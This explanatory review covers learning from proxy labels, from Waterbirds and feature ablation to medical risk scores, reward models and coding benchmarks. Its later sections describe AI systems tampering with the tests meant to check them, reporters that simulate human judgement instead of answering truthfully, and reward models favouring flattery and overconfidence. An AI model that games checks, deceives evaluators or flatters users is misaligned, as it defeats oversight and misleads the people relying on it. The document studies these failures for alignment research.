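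A fairer comparison gave the other methods new labels as well. DivDis with four labels did better than both deep feature reweighting with 128 labels and ordinary training with 128 labelled examples added. However, only DivDis used the unlabelled images, and on Waterbirds these were almost ideal because they came from the validation set, where about half of the images are divergent cases.

Results were weaker when the truth was hard to learn. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a CIFAR photograph, and each of the four parts alone predicted the training label perfectly. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% for the digit, 75.1% for the house number and 66.1% for the clothing, but only 53.4% for the photograph, where guessing would give 50%. The images were tiny, and even the upper bound for the photograph was 68.7%. Still, if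 the photograph had been the truth, none of the heads would have done much better than guessing.

The gain was also small on the NIH chest X-rays, which do contain counterexamples. DivDis raised the AUROC for collapsed lungs without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737.

### What its success depends on

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They assumed that someone always picks the best head, so any failures in their tests come from the search for different rules, not the choice between them.

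Performance depended heavily on how often the proxy matched the truth in the unlabelled data. DivDis pushes the heads toward independent answers, which is correct if the proxy matches the truth in half of the unlabelled cases. D-BAT trains a second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled case, which is correct if the proxy is always wrong there. On digits paired with vehicles, each method did best when the data fit its assumption and lost up to 30 percentage points when the data didn't.

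The earlier formula shows why DivDis has this problem. If the background matched the bird in 95% of the unlabelled images, a bird head and a background head would have a mutual information of about 0.49, and the penalty would push them away from the two rules they are supposed to learn. A developer who doesn't know the proxy can't check for this problem, because they can't measure how often the proxy is wrong. If the proxy is right in all the unlabelled data too, neither method can do better than chance.

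The network and its pretraining mattered as well. The second-best choice scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and no single network was best on both main datasets. The network with the highest ImageNet score performed poorly with both methods, so a high ImageNet score was not a reliable guide. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a ResNet-18. With the same training images but a different unlabelled set, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%.

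More heads did not make up for a poor choice of pretraining. With the second-best pretraining on the fully correlated Waterbirds images, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues proved that variety among classifiers guarantees very little on its own. With *n* unlabelled examples, there can be 2*n* − 1 classifiers that all disagree with one another on at least half of the examples, without any of them doing better than chance. For example, given two pictures of waterbirds, three classifiers could answer land and land, land and water, and water and land. Each pair of classifiers disagrees on at least one picture, but none of the three gets more than one picture right.

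Besides a few labels, DivDis therefore needs unlabelled cases in which the proxy fails about as often as the method assumes, and a network that can learn the truth easily enough. It uses the labels only to choose which of the resulting heads to keep.

Armstrong and colleagues used the same general idea in CoinRun. Their agent recorded the first 50 steps in each of 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm then proposed two goals, one corresponding to the coin and the other to the end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%.

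The improvement is real, but the paper's claim to have solved the problem is too strong, because the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The paper also reports no score for an agent trained with the true reward in the same levels, so it is hard to tell how many misses were due to the wrong goal. The company Aligned AI has kept the algorithm proprietary.

### Removing the proxy inside the network

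Another approach is to remove the proxy from a network's internal features, if a person can recognise it there. This needs no cases, labelled or unlabelled, where proxy and truth diverge. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) call their version SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that re-express a model's activations in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Such features are often easier to interpret than single units.

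1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training set. There were 67.
2. For each feature, look at the pieces of general text that activate it most strongly and decide whether it has anything to do with the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, many of them because they responded to gendered language.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still missing.

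The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that recognised the profession perfectly would match the gender label only 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
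| 55 single units removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns also show how each classifier did where gender pointed to the right profession and where it pointed to the wrong one. If *P* is the accuracy for profession and *G* the accuracy for gender, then in a balanced test set

$$A_{\text{agree}} = P + G - 0.5, \qquad A_{\text{diverge}} = P - G + 0.5$$

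The original classifier was right on 99.3% of male professors and female nurses but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, it was right on 95.1% and 91.1%, respectively. This is close to the result of training on balanced data, even though the classifier's training data included no one from the second group. Retraining on biased data was safe here because SHIFT had removed most of the gender information available to the classifier.

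The comparison with single units shows how much SHIFT depends on interpretable features. The researchers could interpret almost none of the units. Even when they used gender labels from the balanced set to choose which 55 to remove, worst-group accuracy was only 41.5%.

SHIFT uses a person's judgement about what is relevant to the task to separate the proxy from the truth. Marks and colleagues point out that the person doesn't have to know the proxy in advance. But they had built the training set themselves and knew what to expect, and gender is about as easy to recognise as a proxy in text can be.

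Later work has tried to reduce the human effort. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the person with a language model that judges which features are relevant, or with a probe trained to detect the proxy. The probe is less general because it requires labels for the proxy, so someone must already know what the proxy is. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the biography test to three language models and finds the important features by a different method, but a person still identifies the ones related to gender.

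Helena Casademunt and colleagues moved the removal into training itself in a 2025 method called *concept ablation fine-tuning*. A person first identifies directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. If *v* is such a direction, with length 1, then during fine-tuning the method replaces each list of activations *h* with

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

This removes the part of *h* that lies along *v*, so fine-tuning can't reduce the error by relying on it. One of the three tasks involved models that learn to write insecure code and then start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The code examples don't determine how a model should answer those questions. The method reduced harmful answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was fine-tuned on. As with SHIFT, the extra information is a person's judgement about which concepts the model should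 not use.

Both methods require the proxy to have its own features or directions. Le and colleagues found units that mixed lesions with patches, and removing one of these would also remove some of the information about lesions. A scanner's traces would be even harder to remove, because a person would probably not recognise them. The person also has to know what the labels are supposed to mean. If they found one feature for the digit and another for the vehicle in Shah and colleagues' images, they could not tell which to delete without knowing which one the label was meant to describe.

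## Why is it harder when only the proxy is recorded on the cases where it fails?

The third way to treat the 240 divergent images in Waterbirds is to keep them in the training set and label them by background. These 240 proxy labels look the same as the 4,555 correct ones.

### Counting the errors

A model could learn a rule that predicts from the bird or one that predicts from the background. The table shows how many training labels each rule gets wrong.

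| Labels on the 240 divergent images | Errors of the bird rule | Errors of the background rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels (the bird) | 0 | 240 |
| None (images removed) | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy labels (the background) | 240 | 0 |

Ordinary training reduces average error, so when the images where the proxy fails have true labels, a model does better by using the bird than by using the proxy. If those images are removed, the two rules do equally well. If they are labelled with the proxy instead, training penalises a model for using the bird. Testing on held-out images labelled the same way doesn't reveal the problem, because a model that recognised every bird would score about 95%, while one that ignored the birds and followed the proxy would score 100%.

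The earlier two-feature example shows the same reversal. Adding one divergent case with its true label changed the smallest weights from (0.1, 0.3) to (1, 0). If that case has the proxy's label instead, the new condition is $-w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1$ and the smallest weights become (0, ⅓), so the weight on the truth falls from 0.1 to 0.

Collecting more data of the same kind makes this worse. With ten times as many images, the bird rule would make 2,400 errors and the background rule none. Kasetty and colleagues' compression argument also reverses, because the bird rule now needs the growing list of corrections. Even if the bird rule took 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the background rule, it would lose that advantage after about 3,500 images.

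A large network could avoid the 240 errors by recognising birds and memorising the exceptions. But if training favours the solution that needs the least memorising, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed, the network will still tend to rely on the background, which has no exceptions to memorise.

### Why random errors do less harm

Wrong labels do not always favour the proxy. Suppose the images have bird labels, but someone flips 10% of them at random. The bird rule then gets about 480 labels wrong, the flipped ones. The background rule gets about 672 wrong: about 456 flipped labels among the 4,555 images where bird and background match, and about 216 unflipped labels among the other 240. The bird rule still fits the labels better, even though twice as many labels are wrong as in the proxy-labelled set.

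The two rules give the same answer on the 4,555 matching images, so label errors there add equally to both totals. Only the labels on the 240 divergent images affect which rule does better, and the bird rule does better if more than half of those labels are correct.

| Wrong labels | Expected number | Errors of the bird rule | Errors of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all labels, at random | 480 | 480 | 672 |
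| 30% of all labels, at random | 1,439 | 1,439 | 1,535 |
| 40% of the divergent images | 96 | 96 | 144 |
| All of the divergent images | 240 | 240 | 0 |

With two classes, random flipping removes the bird rule's lead only when 50% of the labels are flipped. The limit is higher with more classes, because the wrong labels are spread among them. According to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), an ideal classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories would tolerate random errors in up to 99.9% of the labels. A real network with limited data would presumably lose accuracy at much lower error rates.

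The third row of the table shows that errors can depend on the input without favouring the proxy. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) concludes that a learner can still find the right classifier from labels whose error rate varies with the input. These errors become harmful when the wrong label is more likely than the right one for some recognisable kind of input.

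Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this into a measure called *relative signal strength*. For two classes, let η(x) be the probability that input *x* truly belongs to the first class, and $\tilde\eta(x)$ the probability that its recorded label is the first class. The signal strength is

$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-\tfrac12}{\eta(x)-\tfrac12},\;0\right\}$$

For a gull in a forest, η is 1 if "waterbird" is the first class. With 10% random label errors, $\tilde\eta$ is 0.9 and the signal strength is 0.8. If 40% of such images have the wrong label, the signal strength falls to 0.2. If the labels record the background instead of the bird, it is zero.

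Zhu and colleagues proved limits on what a learner can achieve from the recorded labels alone. Suppose the signal is weak or absent on a share ε of the inputs. With two classes, no method can guarantee an extra error below ε/2 on every problem of this kind, however much data it has. Ordinary training, which ignores the possibility of wrong labels, guarantees an extra error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. For ε = 5%, these bounds are 2.5% and 5% plus the shrinking term, so with ample data a better method can at most halve the guaranteed bound. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, similarly concluded that learning from such labels is impossible without some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

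An extra error that averages 5% on data like the training set can be much larger on other data. On proxy-labelled Waterbirds, all of the extra error falls on the divergent images, which make up half of the standard test set.

The wrong labels would do much less harm if the model couldn't see what caused them. Suppose someone replaces every background with plain grey but keeps the background labels. The same 240 labels, about 5% of the total, are still wrong, but a model can no longer predict which ones, because the dataset's builders assigned the unusual backgrounds without regard to the bird's appearance. The bird rule is then the best one available. This remedy works only if someone knows the proxy and can remove it.

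### Why the usual corrections have nothing to work on

The methods that worked on Waterbirds gave more influence to the counterexamples, but the proxy-labelled set has none. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) make this point about AI systems that interfere with the measurements meant to check their work, such as a program that changes its own tests so that they pass. The measurements are the proxy, and the truth is whether the system did the task. Roger and colleagues note that upsampling and deep feature reweighting can't be applied directly because there are no known examples of tampering to upsample.

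Importance reweighting shows the difficulty in its formula. As Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe it, the method multiplies the loss on each training example by

$$\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x,y)}$$

so that examples that are rare in training but common in use count for more. For a waterbird on land with the label "waterbird", the denominator is zero. There is no such example to multiply.

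Group methods have the same problem. Sorting the proxy-labelled images by label and background gives only two groups, 3,554 "landbirds" on land and 1,241 "waterbirds" on water. The background rule makes no errors in either, so group DRO has no worse group to improve. Separating out the 240 images where bird and background disagree would require knowing the bird in each picture. With two classes, anyone who could find those images could correct their labels by reversing them. In the original dataset, the labels already recorded the bird, so group labels only had to add the background.

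Some methods would even push the model toward the proxy. If the first model in *Just Train Twice* had learned to recognise birds, its mistakes would be the 240 images with wrong labels, and the second model would give those images more weight. Invariant risk minimisation would also favour the wrong feature. In the earlier example of the two photographers, labelling images by background would make the background a perfect predictor in both collections, while the bird's reliability would differ between them. The method would therefore penalise the model for relying on the bird.

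Better labels for part of the data would help only if they covered cases where the proxy fails. Roger and colleagues assume that developers have a *trusted set*, whose labels are known to equal the truth, and a larger *untrusted set*, whose labels may be only the proxy. The trusted set contains only cases simple enough for people to understand, none of which involve tampering. Training on it alone therefore results in the same tie as in the second row of the first table.

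Keeping the untrusted inputs but ignoring their labels turns the problem into *domain adaptation*, in which a model learns from labelled data of one kind and unlabelled data of another. Roger and colleagues point out that domain adaptation methods struggle when two different rules both fit the labelled data, as they do here. They suggest that methods could use the untrusted measurements to avoid the wrong rule, and built four text datasets to test this.

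### The honest reporter and the human simulator

In the background-labelled Waterbirds set, the proxy is visible in the picture, but a proxy can also be the judgement of the person who supplies the labels. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a video of the room and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would protect the diamond, but others would let a thief take it and leave a picture of a diamond in front of the camera.

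To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People watch videos and answer the questions, and the reporter trains on their answers. Two quite different reporters could result:

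- The *direct translator*, or honest reporter, finds what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and puts that into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The truth is whether the diamond is there, and the proxy is whether a person would think so. Suppose the training set has 10,000 videos, and a hidden fake misleads the people labeling them in 20 cases. The honest reporter disagrees with 20 labels and the human simulator with none, just as the bird rule disagreed with 240 labels and the background rule with none. If the people make no mistakes, both reporters match every label. Training could still produce the human simulator, which would then fail on plans too sophisticated for people to see through.

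Christiano and colleagues consider the tie the more fundamental obstacle and are fairly optimistic about handling the mistakes. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, and using AI critics to point out possible human errors. Developers could also look for the few examples that most strongly push the model toward the human simulator, then recheck or discard them. If training already somewhat favoured the honest reporter, a few mistakes would not reverse that. If a reporter could learn honesty from 10,000 examples, for instance, they would expect to tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

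That optimism is reasonable for mistakes that someone could find by looking harder, but not for whole classes of cases that nobody can judge. Christiano and colleagues would therefore train only on questions that people can answer confidently. That training leaves the tie in place, so they looked for ways to break it.

One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the results. The operator knows about tampering that observers would miss, so these labels are counterexamples to the simplest human simulator. But a reporter that reasoned as well as possible with human concepts could also spot the operator's tricks. It could match the new labels and still miss tampering that relied on facts no human knows.

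Another idea is to penalise complexity. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while the honest reporter needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The penalty might therefore favour the honest reporter if the predictor were simple. But as the predictor grows, the dictionary could grow without limit while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

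*ELK prize results*, published later by the same group, the Alignment Research Center, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could pass that test by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations that a person would find plausible. These counterexamples are thought experiments, and the researchers reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. The counterexamples therefore show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but they provide little evidence about how often the methods would fail in practice.

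### Two impossibility theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument. Its diagram of causes and effects includes an agent, which answers questions, and an evaluator, which rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own model of the world. An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change to its environment.

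They first prove that if an agent has enough information to determine the truth and is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers who could always reward the truth would therefore also reward honesty. The two main theorems cover evaluators who can't always see the truth.

The first theorem concerns *learnable mistakes*. An evaluator makes one if, for some question in training, its most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent can observe. If the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and gives the answer the evaluator would give. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, since the evaluator need not be human.

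In their example, an agent judges whether computer code is correct. Suppose 100 programs share a subtle bug that the agent can detect, and a human engineer wrongly approves 90 of them. Answering "correct" earns 90 rewards and answering "incorrect" earns 10, so the agent earns more by giving the false answer. If the engineer approved only 30, and the agent couldn't predict which, the honest answer would earn 70 rewards and the false answer 30. The false answer earns more once the engineer approves over half of the programs, the same threshold as for the labels on the 240 divergent images. Friedl and colleagues also note that honesty may remain the best policy when mistakes are unpredictable.

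The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. "Say what is true" and "say what the evaluator would conclude" therefore earn the same reward on every training question. If the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning it could produce any of them as far as its developers know, it may produce the evaluation simulator. CoinRun had the same ambiguity, because going right and going to the coin earned the same reward.

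With learnable mistakes, training is certain to produce the wrong agent, because an honest agent would earn less reward. The second result, for a perfect evaluator, is weaker: training could produce the wrong agent, but the theorem gives no probability. This result also follows almost directly from the definition of indifference, so its practical importance depends on whether real training methods are indifferent. The paper's title is too strong, because an indifferent method could still produce an honest agent, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee of one.

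### What the theorems leave open

The mathematics assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward, which would be false for an assistant whose advice changes what people do. It also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. Without shared variables, honesty would probably be harder to obtain, because it would no longer be clear what an honest answer about a human concept means.

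The assumption of full capability matters more for the first theorem, which concerns agents that earn as much reward as possible across the whole training distribution. A real network sees a limited number of examples and learns some patterns more easily than others. If an engineer's blind spots were much harder to learn than the correctness of code, a network might learn correctness, memorise the exceptions, and then answer honestly about new programs. On Waterbirds the background is easy to learn, so there is less reason to expect a similar result.

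The second theorem assumes an indifferent training method, so it would not apply to one known to favour honest solutions. Such a preference could also outweigh a limited number of learnable mistakes. In the compression account, a 1,000-bit advantage for the bird rule would outweigh about 150 proxy-labelled images in a set the size of Waterbirds, but not 240. However, it is hard to find a preference that reliably favours the truth, and even an apparently good candidate, such as a penalty on complexity, can fail.

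The theorems also don't cover methods that add information from inside the network to the feedback on its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods for this. Removing the features that encode the proxy, as Marks and colleagues did with gender, could have the same effect as painting the backgrounds grey, because the model could no longer predict which labels were wrong. For a human simulator, that would mean finding the features that represent what a person would believe and separating them from those that represent what is true, even though the two agree in most of the training data.

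## Which real systems learn from labels that are themselves proxies?

Developers often use a proxy as the label because it is already on file and the truth is hard to measure, which is similar to labeling birds by their background. Training then penalizes correct predictions wherever the proxy differs from the truth. Researchers found where this happens in three well-studied cases, though the effort required varied widely.

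### Health costs in place of health needs

Care-management programmes in the United States give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its makers trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year. Sicker people generally cost more, but cost is a poor measure of need for people who are ill and get little treatment.

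The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' later costs and with how ill they were.

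| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median risk score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of risk scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test on held-out cost data would have shown almost nothing wrong. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Their care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest reasons including trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination.

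The researchers could see the gap because the hospital also kept diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. At a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, so the result does not depend on how one counts chronic conditions. But all these records come from people who saw a doctor, so if Black patients saw doctors less often when ill, the records would understate their needs and the true gap would be larger.

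To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model had to predict. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
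| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The paper's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which would not be available to any algorithm in advance. It also never moved white patients up from below the cutoff, though some were presumably sicker than people above it. The retrained models are therefore a better guide to what a new label would achieve.

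Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients, but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The model's inputs and training procedure stayed the same.

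### Reward models trained on human preferences

Developers have no existing record of how good a chatbot's answers are, so they often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this method in two stages.

1. Collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for which one a person preferred. Train a *reward model* to give the preferred answer a higher score.
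2. Train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

If $R(x,y)$ is the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers want to know which answer is better, but the label records which one a person chose. These differ when a worse answer looks better, for example because it is longer, sounds more confident or agrees with the user.

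Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from this training was due to length. On WebGPT, a set of human judgements about long answers to questions, training raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 when they compared answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain was not due to length. On two other datasets, that share was 27% and 53%.

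They then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting chatbot beat the original in 56% of comparisons, and the one trained on the real reward model did so in 58%. But the judges were language models, which may also have favored long answers. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT training pairs by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. That accuracy measures agreement with human choices, so some of the drop may mean that the model no longer favored longer answers as people do.

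Developers have since tried to reduce reward models' preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leading one on a standard benchmark. They paired a wrong answer to a school maths problem with a correct answer that was either concise or wordy. An older model built on DeBERTa favoured the wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Confidence also still affected the models' choices, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty.

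The same team tested agreement by adding a suggested answer to the user's question, using only questions the reward model had got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
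| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer only 60% of the time even when the user suggested it, so some of its errors probably come from general instability. Instability can't explain the errors of the AllenAI model, which almost always followed a correct suggestion and followed a wrong one more than half the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also found that, for many questions containing a misconception, public reward models on average gave higher scores to responses that agreed with the misconception than to responses that corrected it.

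A reward model might learn these preferences by generalising badly from good labels, or the labels might favour agreement. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has evidence for the second explanation. Its reward model adds up weighted scores for named behaviours, so anyone can see each weight. The labels came from Gemma, a language model that was supposed to follow written guidance explicitly discouraging flattery. The reward model fitted to those labels still gave flattery a positive weight.

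### When optimising the score lowers quality

A reward model's mistakes matter more once another model is trained to maximise its score. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth, because enough human judgements would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

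They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{gold}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

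Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. If the peak came at *n* = 20, for instance, choosing the answer with the highest reward-model score from about 9,700 would be no better than taking one at random. The researchers chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a similar curve but declined more slowly.

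Random error in the scores would not be enough to cause the decline. If quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, selecting for a higher score still raises quality, by a fixed share of the increase in the score:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality})+\text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, and the real part never shrinks. The errors must therefore have been of a different kind, perhaps because the reward models were least reliable on answers unlike those in their training data.

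Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger chatbot did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point. These are GPT-3-era models, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall when models are trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

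The experiment was easier than real training in one respect. Every training label was correct by the gold model's standard, but the small models still failed. Human raters make mistakes, and a chatbot could exploit those mistakes even if the reward model copied the raters perfectly. The raters would then rate the chatbot's answers higher as the score rose, and would not notice that the answers were getting worse.

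### Repairing one bias at a time

Fein and colleagues removed biases from reward models with much the same projection as concept ablation fine-tuning. They averaged a model's activations on wordy correct answers and on concise ones, took the difference between the averages as the direction for length, and removed the activations' component along it. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Accuracy from picking the best of 64 answers to maths problems rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

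The method failed for agreement because it could not make the models resist wrong suggestions without also making them worse at accepting correct ones or causing other problems. Users who are right and users who are wrong may look very similar to the reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* had more success by increasing the penalty on flattery, which substantially reduced the effect of users' stated opinions on the scores. This approach requires a reward model that measures flattery separately from other behaviours.

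Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot with a modern reward model and subtracted points for length. With the heaviest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage, though some of the lost accuracy may come from brevity itself rather than overconfidence. In a separate check on eight models, answers that agreed with a person who was wrong were about 125 characters shorter than other answers. A length penalty could therefore also favour flattery, though it did not noticeably do so in the training run.

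The usual tests would miss this kind of failure because they score a fixed set of answers, while a trained chatbot writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a repair that works and one that only shifts the problem can have identical results on such a test, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. One published method for removing length bias reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a pool of prompts. But a chatbot chooses among answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after this correction.

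Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs, none of which came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. The survey includes a method by Fein and colleagues, largely the same team, that improved results on four of five reward models.

Better test sets help with part of the problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses one in which the better answer always has the plainer style, so a preference for style leads to the wrong choice. Another uses people's choices as the correct answers, so it can't reveal a bias that people share.

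### Passing tests in place of correct code

Developers use automated tests to reward coding models in training and to grade them. The truth is whether the code does what someone asked for, and the label is whether it passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark, has 500 problems from real Python projects. For each problem, a model reads a report of a bug or missing feature and changes the code without seeing the tests. The changed code must pass tests that failed before the project's original fix, and *regression tests* that passed both before and after it.

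OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the request didn't include. For example, one request described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

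Flawed tests make a problem hard to solve, so they were bound to be common in this sample. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also marks the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

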